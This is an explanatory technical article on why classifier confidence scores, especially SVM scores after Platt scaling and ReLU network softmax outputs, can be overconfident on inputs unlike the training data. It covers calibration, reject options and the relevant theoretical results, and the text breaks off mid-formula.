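# Why classifier confidence scores can mislead far from the training data: support vector machines, predictive probability and reject options

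## Classifier scores, probabilities and the option to reject

A classifier is a program trained on examples whose classes are known to sort new inputs into a fixed list of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that recognize road signs or look for disease in eye scans. Most classifiers also output a score with each class, which users tend to read as the probability that the class is correct. The score can be a very poor estimate of that probability when an input resembles nothing in the training data.

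A classifier trained only on images of stop signs and signs that prohibit lorries has two possible outputs, "stop" and "lorries prohibited". If a car's camera sends it a picture of a yield sign, it returns one of these with a score attached, and either answer is wrong. A low score would let the car slow down or call for a human, but nothing in this setup guarantees a low score. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) tested this case in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*. Their methods included the support vector machine (SVM), a widely used classifier that separates two classes by a boundary.

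### What a discriminative model leaves out

Write x for the input (for a picture, a list of numbers computed from its pixels) and y for the class. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the textbook division. A generative method estimates P(y), how common each class is, and P(x|y), how inputs of each class are spread, and then obtains the class probabilities by Bayes' rule:

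P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), where P(x) is the sum of P(x|y) P(y) over all classes.

A discriminative method skips all this and learns P(y|x) directly, which captures how the classes differ but not where inputs lie. Bishop and Lasserre, in *Generative or Discriminative?*, call this the most common approach. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gives a good reason for its popularity. It compared a standard method of each kind and found that the discriminative one had lower error as the training data grew without limit. The generative one approached its own higher error limit with fewer examples, so it could be more accurate on small training sets.

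As an invented example, suppose a generative model assigns the yield-sign picture a density of 10⁻⁹ under "stop" and 10⁻¹² under "lorries prohibited", while an ordinary training picture gets a density near 1. If the two signs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "stop" a probability of 0.999, even though the picture looks almost nothing like either sign, because only the ratio of the two densities matters. The class probability of a generative model can therefore mislead in the same way as that of a discriminative model, which is fitted directly. But the generative model also contains P(x), here about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the discriminative model lacks and which an engineer can use to set an alarm.

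In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth addressed this problem in fault monitoring, where the training data did not include every kind of fault. He proposed building both a discriminative model for the classes and a density model for the inputs. In *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, Mundt (2019) later found that a generative approach was better than discriminative ones at rejecting inputs from unseen classes, and asked whether classifiers need to be generative for this purpose. Adding a density model does not guarantee a solution, because the density is estimated from the same training data and can be wrong where those data are sparse.

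Adding a third class, "none of the above", to a two-class classifier is difficult because the new class needs its own training examples. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, discuss a system that reads handwritten zip codes and encounters a squashed bug on the page. Its ten scores, one per digit, must sum to one, so it labels the bug as a digit. Training an eleventh class would require data that represent everything a digit is not, which developers rarely have.

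### The SVM decision function

An SVM computes a single real number for each input, the decision value:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. Each has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a weight αᵢ learned in training. The kernel k(xᵢ, x) measures how similar the new input x is to xᵢ, and b is a constant offset. The classifier assigns x to the +1 class if f(x) is positive and to the −1 class if it is negative. The decision boundary is where f(x) = 0.

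The margin of an input is its distance from this boundary and is proportional to the size of the decision value. An SVM picks the boundary that separates the training classes and makes the smallest margin of any training example as large as possible. When the classes overlap, the usual version lets some examples sit too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, at a penalty. Only the examples that determine the boundary, called support vectors, have a weight αᵢ above zero. Deleting all the other training examples and retraining would not change the boundary.

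Suppose each sign is described by a single feature. The stop sign nearest the other class has feature value 3, and the nearest lorry sign has value 1. Training gives each a weight of 0.5 and sets b = −2. With the simplest kernel, which multiplies its two inputs, f(x) = 0.5 · 3x − 0.5 · 1x − 2 = x − 2. The boundary is at 2, halfway between the two support vectors, which get decision values of +1 and −1. An input at 2.5 gets 0.5, and an input at 4 gets 2.

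That simplest kernel is the linear kernel. It multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products (plus, in some versions, a constant), and the boundary it yields is a straight line or a flat plane. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel works by distance instead:

k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / 2l²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and decreases as they move apart, to 0.61 at a distance of one length scale l, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The decision value at x therefore depends mainly on nearby support vectors, each of which counts towards its own class, and the boundary can curve around clusters of data. The boundary is still flat and still has a margin in a transformed space that the kernel defines implicitly, but the classifier doesn't need to compute coordinates in that space.

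Grimmett and colleagues describe the decision value as an uncalibrated real value. It is not a probability, and a value of 2 does not mean twice the certainty of a value of 1. The usual way to convert decision values to probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from one to the other.

### Confidence and calibration

When a classifier outputs a predictive probability for each class, its confidence is the probability of the class it chose. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that estimates the chance of retinal disease from eye scans. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease show disease.

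The standard way to check calibration is a reliability diagram. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Here is an invented classifier on 1,000 test inputs.

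| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 56 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.07. The top bin, where the classifier's confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 85%, contributes 0.06 of this.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its scores are uninformative or badly wrong for some kinds of input. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet. Averaging also hides small groups of bad errors. If 20 yield signs were added to the test above, all misclassified with confidence 0.95, the ECE would rise only from 0.07 to about 0.09. A test set would normally contain no yield signs, so these errors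 would not affect the ECE at all.

Calibration depends on both the classifier and the inputs it receives. When the inputs in use differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, a calibrated classifier can lose its calibration. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. Engineers who expect snow can prepare for it, but good calibration in the laboratory is not guaranteed to carry over to shifts that nobody foresaw.

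### Two sources of doubt

Some predictions are uncertain because the classes overlap. If a branch hides so much of a sign that the visible part fits a stop sign and a lorry sign equally well, more training data will not settle which it is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for dice. The yield sign is uncertain because data are missing, and a few hundred labelled yield signs would fix that. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic.

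A reject option is a rule that lets the classifier abstain, and it can target either kind of doubt. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. Its definition of ambiguity includes cases where the model is too simple for its task, such as a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) limits ambiguity rejection to aleatoric doubt and treats a poor choice of model as a source of epistemic doubt. The yield sign is a case for novelty rejection under both definitions. Novel inputs also come from broken sensors, gradual change in the world and people who craft inputs to fool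 the classifier.

Ruggieri and Pugnana illustrate the two rejection rules for an SVM. Ambiguity rejection discards inputs in a strip along the decision boundary, while novelty rejection discards those outside the region that the training points occupy. An input can be far from the strip on the "stop" side and also far outside that region, in which case ambiguity rejection alone would accept it.

The two rules therefore need different information. A rejector placed in front of the classifier uses only x, which suits novelty rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system of this type, which withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. A rejector placed behind the classifier can use its confidence, which makes ambiguity rejection possible, and it needs no second model. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the quality of such a rejector depends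 heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how low a classifier's confidence must fall before it should reject an input rather than label it. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection d. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while rejecting always has a loss of d. The classifier should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. With d = 0.2, it answers when p is at least 0.8. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so the rule never rejects when d is 0.5 or more. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the general rule for errors of unequal loss, which is to reject when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss of rejecting.

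The rule works fairly well even with imprecise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that at a rejection cost of 0.2, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8. Errors change the decision when they move an input's estimated probability across that threshold.

Errors in the estimated probabilities do harm the reject option, because Chow's proof that his rule is optimal assumes the true class probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that with erroneous estimates the rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections. The 2000 paper proposes a separate threshold for each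 class. This can help if the classifier overrates stop signs in general, but it cannot separate a yield sign with a "stop" probability of 0.97 from a real stop sign with the same probability.

Both available answers are wrong for the yield sign, so either one incurs a loss of 1, and abstaining is better at any d below 1. But the predictive probabilities of the two classes must sum to one. If the larger is 0.97, Chow's rule with d = 0.2 computes an expected loss of 0.03 and accepts the answer.

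### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a classifier with a reject option. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. In symbols, let g(x) be 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one, and let E stand for the average over inputs:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error × g(x)] / coverage

The invented classifier in the table above makes 218 errors if it answers all 1,000 inputs, a risk of 21.8% at full coverage. Suppose for simplicity that every prediction has its bin's mean confidence. A threshold of 0.7 then drops the bottom bin and leaves 174 errors in 900 answers, a risk of 19.3% at 90% coverage. A threshold of 0.9 leaves 90 errors in 600 answers, a risk of 15% at 60% coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

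An operator can assign a fixed loss to rejection, as Chow did, cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same strategy, which is to accept inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, possibly deciding at random when the expected loss equals the threshold. The score used for rejection therefore has to rank inputs correctly from safest to riskiest, and its exact values matter only for setting the threshold.

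Unfamiliar inputs with high confidence disrupt the ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones, and moving the threshold does not fix it. Suppose we add 200 yield signs, each with confidence 0.95, to the 1,000 inputs. At the threshold of 0.9, the classifier now accepts 800 of the 1,200 inputs and gets 290 of those 800 wrong. Selective risk rises from 15% to 36%, but an operator who doesn't know the right answers can measure only coverage, which rises from 60% to 67%.

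## What an SVM score estimates

An SVM's decision value would not become a probability even with unlimited training data. The obstacle is the quantity that training minimises:

λ‖f‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term penalises complicated functions, with a strength λ that the user sets. The second averages a penalty called the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f), over the n training examples. A stop sign (y = +1) has a loss of 2 if its decision value f is −1, a loss of 1 if it lies on the boundary (f = 0), and no loss if f is 1 or more. Raising a stop sign's decision value from 1 to 5 therefore does not reduce its loss.

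### The best decision value at one input

Take an input that occurs many times in the data, and let p be the share of its occurrences that belong to the +1 class. The average hinge loss there is

p · max(0, 1 − f) + (1 − p) · max(0, 1 + f)

For f between −1 and 1 this simplifies to 1 + f(1 − 2p). If p is above 0.5, the bracket is negative, and the loss falls in a straight line as f rises to 1. Beyond 1 the examples of the +1 class have no loss left to save, while the loss from the others, (1 − p)(1 + f), keeps growing. The best f is therefore +1 for every p above 0.5 and, by symmetry, −1 for every p below it. (At p = 1 exactly, larger values do equally well.)

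With p = 0.6, the average loss is 1 at f = 0, 0.8 at f = 1 and 1.2 at f = 2. With p = 0.99, the three losses are 1, 0.02 and 0.03. The loss is lowest at f = 1 in both cases, although the lowest value differs greatly between them.

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y f)) instead of the hinge loss. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives exp(f) = p/(1 − p), so the best f is the logarithm of the odds, which determines p. The average of the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f)², is smallest at f = 2p − 1, which also determines p.

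| Probability p of the +1 class | Best f, hinge loss | Best f, squared hinge loss | Best f, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.405 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.595 |

The result for the hinge loss comes from *Support Vector Machines and the Bayes Rule in Classification* (Lin, 2002), which showed that, as the amount of data grows, SVMs tend towards functions directly related to the Bayes rule, which picks the more probable class. Zhu and Hastie, citing Lin, write that the SVM estimates only the sign of p − 1/2. That sign is enough for a classifier that must always answer. But Chow's rule with a rejection loss of 0.2 depends on whether the larger class probability is above 0.8, and in the large-data limit an SVM gives the same decision value to an input with p = 0.6 as to one with p = 0.99.

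A real SVM has limited data and a penalty on complicated functions, so its decision values vary smoothly instead of jumping from −1 to +1. Rüping, in *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*, explains which of these values carry information. Examples with y f (the label times the decision value) below 1 incur a loss, so training tends to rank them, giving higher y f to those that look more like the rest of their class. Examples beyond 1 incur no loss, so the loss does not rank them. He illustrated this with two bell-shaped classes on a line, centred at 0 and 2. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the SVM's output was essentially constant. The true probability of the upper class, if both are equally common, rises from 0.88 at its centre to 0.98 one unit further out.

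Some SVM programs don't use the plain hinge loss. According to *Support Vector Machines*, in the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, the library's fast linear version uses the squared hinge. The derivation above doesn't apply to that version, although a linear function can match 2p − 1 only where p changes linearly.

### Sparseness against probability estimation

One reason to use the hinge loss, even though other losses let us estimate p, is that a trained SVM has to store only its support vectors, and having fewer of them makes predictions faster. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, analysed the trade-off between this sparseness and the ability to estimate p.

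Ingo Steinwart showed that, with the hinge loss and a suitable kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors approaches twice the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve as the training set grows. Suppose the probability of the positive class is either 0.9 or 0.1 at every input. The best possible classifier is then wrong 10% of the time, and about 20% of the examples become support vectors. With the squared hinge loss, every example at an input where both classes can occur becomes a support vector, so in this case all of them do.

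Bartlett and Tewari proved that, under mild conditions, this conflict between having few support vectors and estimating probabilities is general for convex losses. If the decision value is to identify where the probability is 0.8, the threshold in Chow's rule for a rejection loss of 0.2, then in the limit of infinite data every training example at an input with p between 0.2 and 0.8 must become a support vector. Narrowing this range reduces the number of support vectors, but giving up probability estimates somewhere in the middle of it does not.

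They also found losses between the two extremes. One is the sum of one third of the squared hinge and two thirds of the ordinary hinge. Its decision value determines p when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, but stays at +1 or −1 outside that range. In the example with p at 0.9 or 0.1, this loss would make 40% of the training examples support vectors, and its decision value still would not distinguish 0.9 from 0.99. Kernel logistic regression, which combines the logistic loss with a kernel, estimates p over the whole range, but as Zhu and Hastie point out, every training example keeps a nonzero weight.

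All these results describe a limit in which the number of examples grows, the kernel is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, and λ shrinks slowly towards zero. They don't show how uninformative the decision values of a particular SVM trained on a few thousand examples will be.

### The case for the margin as confidence

Still, Rüping gives a reasonable argument for trusting predictions on inputs with a large margin. A small random change can easily move an input across the boundary if it is already close, while an input far away would need a large change. If the true class probability varies continuously with the input, the classifier should be wrong more often near the boundary than far from it.

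Suppose camera noise shifts the input to the previous section's one-feature classifier, f(x) = x − 2, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A sign at 2.5 is one standard deviation from the boundary, and noise flips its predicted class 16% of the time. A sign at 4 is four standard deviations away, and noise flips its predicted class about 3 times in 100,000.

A high SVM score means that the answer is stable under noise, but the answer is correct only if the boundary is also right at that input. Close to the training data, this is a sensible assumption, because a badly placed boundary would misclassify known examples. No nearby examples support it for a yield sign whose feature value is 4. The answer "stop" is just as stable for that sign, but it is wrong every time.

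### Fitting a probability curve

Platt scaling fits its S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to labelled examples. The curve gives the probability of the +1 class at each decision value:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A f + B))

A sets the curve's steepness and is normally negative, so p rises with f. B shifts the curve sideways. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives the full fitting procedure.

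1. Collect decision values for labelled examples that the SVM did not train on, either from a separate set or by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring the rest and rotating the parts. An SVM does better on its own training examples than on new ones, so a curve fitted to those would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.
2. Replace the labels with slightly softened targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, each positive example gets the target (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and each negative one 1/(N₋ + 2). With eight examples of each class, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1; with 98 of each, they are 0.99 and 0.01. Without softening, a small set that the SVM happens to separate perfectly would turn the curve into a vertical step, with every probability at 0 or 1.
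3. Choose the A and B that minimise −Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where tᵢ is the target for example i and pᵢ its probability on the curve. With plain 0/1 labels this would be ordinary maximum likelihood, the choice of the curve under which the observed labels are most probable.

The sigmoid is exact if the decision values of each class are normally distributed with the same variance, because the log-odds are then a linear function of f. With equally common classes, means at +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the log-odds are 2f, so A = −2 and B = 0. Decision values of 0.5, 1 and 2 then correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* warns that the assumption of equal variance can fail when one class is much rarer than the other. It also suggests isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function instead of a sigmoid but overfits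 more easily on small data sets.

Platt published pseudo-code for the fit, and Lin and colleagues found a bug in it. When the code computed the quantity in step 3 for a new A and B, it used the last example's target for every example. Its method of updating A and B was also not guaranteed to reach the minimum. Finally, because computers store numbers with limited precision, 1 − p could round to exactly zero when p was close to one, and the code then had to take the logarithm of zero, which it replaced with −200.

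Lin and colleagues proved that the fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. They replaced the update with a Newton method that provably converges and rewrote the formulas to avoid log(0). They compared the two algorithms, with the bug already fixed in Platt's, on two data sets at 110 SVM settings each. On the sonar data both reached the same result. On the shuttle data Platt's version had an average of 589 overflow errors per fit, and its final value of the minimised quantity averaged 158.62, against 157.83 for the new method. That difference is only about 0.5%, but Platt's version sometimes failed to find a decent solution. The new method has been part of LIBSVM, a standard SVM program, since version 2.6. It finds the best sigmoid more reliably, but the sigmoid still takes only the decision value as its input.

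### SVM probabilities in scikit-learn

Many users get their SVM probabilities from scikit-learn, which runs LIBSVM underneath. In June 2026, scikit-learn's developers deprecated the `probability` option, which turns on Platt scaling, and they plan to remove it in version 1.11 (*Version 1.9*, 2026). Their stated reason is that the option is not thread-safe, meaning that it can misbehave when a program runs several computations at once. This is a fault in the software rather than in Platt scaling, which remains available through the recommended replacement, a general calibration tool called `CalibratedClassifierCV`.

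The reference page for *SVC*, scikit-learn's main SVM classifier, warns that its probabilities will be "meaningless" on very small data sets and may disagree with the predicted class. For example, if A = −2 and B = 0.4, the probability curve crosses 0.5 at f = 0.2. An input with f = 0.1 is on the positive side of the boundary, so the SVM assigns it to the +1 class, but the estimated probability of that class is only 0.45. The scikit-learn user guide adds that Platt's method is "known to have theoretical issues", without naming them, and advises anyone who needs a confidence score but not a probability to use the decision value directly. That advice doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs, because any misleadingly high probability was computed from the decision value.

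### How well the correction works on familiar data

Platt scaling does well on inputs like those in the training data. Rüping compared it with several other methods on 11 data sets, including medical monitoring, insurance and handwritten digits, and tested each method on examples held out from training. He measured the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and predicting 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

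| Method | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 0.1000 | 0.0748 |
| SVM with Platt scaling | 0.0912 | 0.0770 |
| SVM with Rüping's clipped line | 0.0933 | 0.0904 |
| SVM with a fixed S-curve | 0.0975 | 0.0946 |
| SVM with ten bins | 0.1201 | 0.0939 |

The fixed S-curve is a sigmoid with A = −1 and B = 0, values that were not fitted to the data. Platt scaling improved on it by about a fifth with the RBF kernel and by 6% with the linear one. Both curves preserve the order of the SVM's decision values, so the improvement comes from better probabilities, not a better classifier. Rüping's method maps decision values between −1 and 1 linearly to probabilities. Beyond that range, it assigns a constant probability equal to the share of positive examples found there. It performed nearly as well as Platt scaling with the linear kernel but worse with the RBF kernel.

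With the RBF kernel, kernel logistic regression, which estimates probabilities from the start, had a significantly better logarithmic loss than Platt scaling on 6 of the 11 data sets and a significantly worse one on none. With the linear kernel it was better on four and worse on two. These figures suggest that on familiar data SVM probabilities are modestly worse than those of kernel logistic regression, though the derivation from the hinge loss might suggest they are worthless. Training fits one smooth function to all inputs together, so, as Rüping notes, the decision values contain useful information that a calculation at a single point misses.

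Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana studied the same question in 2005 across a range of learning methods, and the scikit-learn calibration guide draws on their work. Classifiers that maximise the margin typically have an S-shaped reliability diagram, because their training focuses on the difficult examples near the boundary. Their scores should be closer to 0 and 1. Platt scaling corrects this pattern well, and isotonic regression does as well or better with more than about 1,000 calibration examples. Both methods would move a typical SVM's scores closer to 0 and 1, which is right for the inputs used in the fit but doesn't help with an input unlike them, such as a yield sign.

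### What calibration secures

The fitted curve estimates P(y|f), the probability of a class given the decision value. A user who reads it as P(y|x), the probability for a particular input, may be misled, because many different inputs can share a decision value and calibration only makes the probability right on average over those in the calibration data.

Suppose 1,000 signs in the calibration data have decision values close to 1.5. Of these, 900 are clean, and 99% of the clean ones are stop signs. The other 100 are badly faded, and only 55% of those are stop signs. In total, 946 of the 1,000 are stop signs, so a well-fitted curve gives each sign a probability of about 0.95. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at this decision value, even though 0.95 is too low for the clean signs and far too high for the faded ones. If half the signs with this value are faded after a hard winter, only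 77% will be stop signs, but the classifier will still output 0.95.

A yield sign with a decision value of 1.5 also gets 0.95. A larger calibration set drawn from the same two classes would make the 0.946 estimate more precise, but the yield sign would still get the same probability. The curve also assigns probabilities to decision values above the range where the calibration set has examples, so that part of the curve is untested.

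The fitting step also doesn't correct the ranking that a reject option depends on. A sigmoid that rises everywhere keeps the class probabilities in the same order as the decision values. If a yield sign has a decision value of 3 and a real stop sign has 1.5, Platt scaling gives the yield sign the higher probability of being a stop sign, whatever the fitted values of A and B. Isotonic regression can make the two probabilities equal but cannot reverse their order.

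### Sollich's probabilistic SVM

Peter Sollich proposed building probabilities into the SVM itself instead of fitting them afterwards. Dividing the training objective by 2λ turns it into ½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f), where C = 1/(2λn). A function that minimises this sum also maximises

exp(−½‖f‖²) × Πᵢ exp(−C · max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)))

This has the form of Bayes' rule applied to functions. The first factor acts as a prior, giving smoother functions higher probability before any data are seen. The remaining factors act as the probability of the observed labels under a given function. On this reading, an ordinary SVM returns only the most probable function.

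The factors for the two labels do not add up to one, as probabilities must. With C = 1, their sum is 0.74 at f = 0, 1.14 at f = 1 and 1.02 at f = 3. Sollich scaled them down so that the sum never exceeds one and assigned the remainder to a third outcome, "don't know". With C = 1, that outcome has a probability of 35% on the boundary (f = 0), zero at f = 1 and at most 12% for any larger f. For any single function, it is therefore most likely where the two classes meet, so it is closer to ambiguity rejection than to a detector of yield signs.

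The next step averages the class probability over all functions, weighted by how probable each is after training, and this average can reflect how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose three functions are equally probable and give a sign the decision values 3, 1 and −2. Leaving "don't know" aside, their probabilities for "stop" are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.05, and the average is 0.64. A method that used only the first function would report 0.98. The average has no simple formula, so software has to approximate it, which takes more computing time than an ordinary SVM. The average also depends on C, which users normally choose for accuracy but which here determines how much noise the model expects in the labels.

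## What happens to confidence far from the training data

Platt scaling uses only the decision value f(x), so confidence far from the training data depends on the value of f(x) there, which depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, f(x) usually grows without limit, and with an RBF kernel, it approaches a constant. The SVM examples below all use the earlier sigmoid with A = −2 and B = 0.

### Linear SVMs

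With a linear kernel, the sum over support vectors reduces to f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. If an input moves a distance t in a direction u (a vector of length 1), its decision value becomes

f(x + t u) = f(x) + t (w·u)

Moving from x to x + tu changes the score f of a linear classifier with weight vector w by t(w·u). Unless w·u is exactly zero, f goes to plus or minus infinity as t grows, and the Platt probability goes to 1 or 0. For example, in the one-feature classifier f(x) = x − 2, whose support vectors lie at 1 and 3, a sign with feature value 12 has a score of 10 and a Platt probability above 0.99999999. That sign is 9 units from the nearest known stop sign, while the two classes are only 2 units apart.

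If w·u is zero, the input moves parallel to the boundary and its score never changes. Suppose each sign also has a second feature, which training gave a weight of zero. Signs at (4, 0) and (4, 1,000,000) then both have a decision value of 2 and a probability of 0.98.

Few directions are exactly parallel to the boundary, but many are nearly parallel when there are many features. With 10,000 features and a w of length 1, w·u for a random direction u is typically about 0.01, so an input must move about 1,000 units before its decision value changes by 10. A linear SVM can therefore give a very unfamiliar input either an extreme score or an ordinary one. Its confidence falls only when the input moves towards the boundary.

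*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes several methods for recognizing inputs from unknown classes. One of them, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that an input counts as a stop sign only if it lies between the two. The second boundary could exclude the sign at 12, but the strip between the boundaries still extends to infinity, so the sign at (4, 1,000,000) would still be classified as a stop sign if the one at (4, 0) was.

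### RBF SVMs

The kernel terms in an RBF SVM's decision value vanish as x moves away from the support vectors. Far from all of them only the offset b is left, and the Platt probability becomes

1 / (1 + exp(A b + B))

An SVM with bias b = 0.8 gives every sufficiently distant input a predicted probability of 0.83, and one with b = 0.1 gives every such input 0.55. With Chow's threshold at 0.8, the first SVM accepts all distant inputs and the second rejects them all.

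The decision value f(x) quickly approaches b as x moves away from the support vectors. If r is the distance from x to the nearest support vector, f(x) differs from b by at most Σαᵢ × exp(−r² / 2l²). If the weights αᵢ sum to 100, the difference is at most 1.1 when r is three length scales, 0.03 at four and 0.0004 at five.

If the length scale is so short that the training examples have almost no influence on each other, the score at each example depends only on its own weight and b. That score must equal +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a lorry sign, so a stop sign needs a weight of 1 − b and a lorry sign a weight of 1 + b, provided the penalty for errors is high enough to allow the larger weights. SVM training also requires the weights of the two classes to have equal sums. With 90 stop signs and 10 lorry signs, 90(1 − b) = 10(1 + b), which gives b = 0.8. With 55 and 45 signs, b would be 0.1.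 The score of a distant yield sign therefore depends only on how many signs of each kind the engineers collected. With a realistic length scale the formula no longer holds, but b still comes entirely from the training data.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that an RBF SVM assigns a bounded region to the positive class if and only if b is negative. This follows from the limit above, because f has the same sign as b far from the training data. The theorem matters most when a system has one SVM per class, trained to separate it from the others, and treats an input as unknown if every SVM returns a negative score. In their two-dimensional example, the SVM for one class had a positive b, so the system would have assigned inputs from an unbounded region to that class. They propose a modified SVM that keeps b negative.

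If b is negative, the two-class sign classifier picks the other class, which is also wrong. With b = −0.8, it labels a yield sign far from the training data "lorries prohibited" with a confidence of 0.83.

Some distance-based methods behave differently from the RBF kernel. *High on Probability, Low on Confidence* (2019) shows this with a classifier that uses the 20 nearest training examples and gives closer ones more weight. The area where the classifier's probability exceeded 0.9 was larger than the area that contained data. The classifier weighs the neighbours only against each other, so if all 20 belong to one class, its probability is 1 however far away they are.

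### ReLU networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to them. The most common such function is the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives one score fₖ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

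pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or the similar leaky ReLU, and average and max pooling. Networks built from these are piecewise affine, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant.

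The theorem's only condition is that no region gives two classes exactly the same linear part. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. A violation would also affect only inputs in the region where it occurs.

In the proof, we multiply an input x by a growing factor t, which moves x away from the origin in a straight line.

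1. The ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back later. Because there are finitely many regions, it must stay in one of them from some t onwards.
2. In that last region, the score of class k is vₖ·x t + aₖ, a straight line in t. For almost every x, one class has a steeper line than all the others. Its lead over each of them then grows without limit.
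3. The softmax probability of that class is 1 divided by 1 + Σ exp(−lead), summed over the other classes. As the leads grow, the exponential terms vanish and the probability tends to 1.

Suppose three classes have the scores 3t, 2.5t + 2 and t in the last region.

| Factor t | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.80 (class 2) |
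| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0.50 (tie) |
| 10 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 0.95 (class 1) |
| 20 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 0.9997 (class 1) |

Confidence falls at first, because the ray crosses a boundary between classes, and then rises towards 1. The theorem does not specify how far away the rise begins.

Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method for neural networks, divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 5, the network in the table still reaches a confidence of 0.9997, but at t = 84 instead of t = 20. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option based on the network's output doesn't help either. A linear SVM with Platt scaling is the special case of a single region. Its score can stay constant in directions parallel to the boundary, and these are the exceptions that "almost any input" allows for.

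Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for RBF networks, whose class scores are sums of Gaussian kernels around the training points with no constant added. With K classes and kernels of the form used above, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ 2l² log(a / log(1 + Kε))

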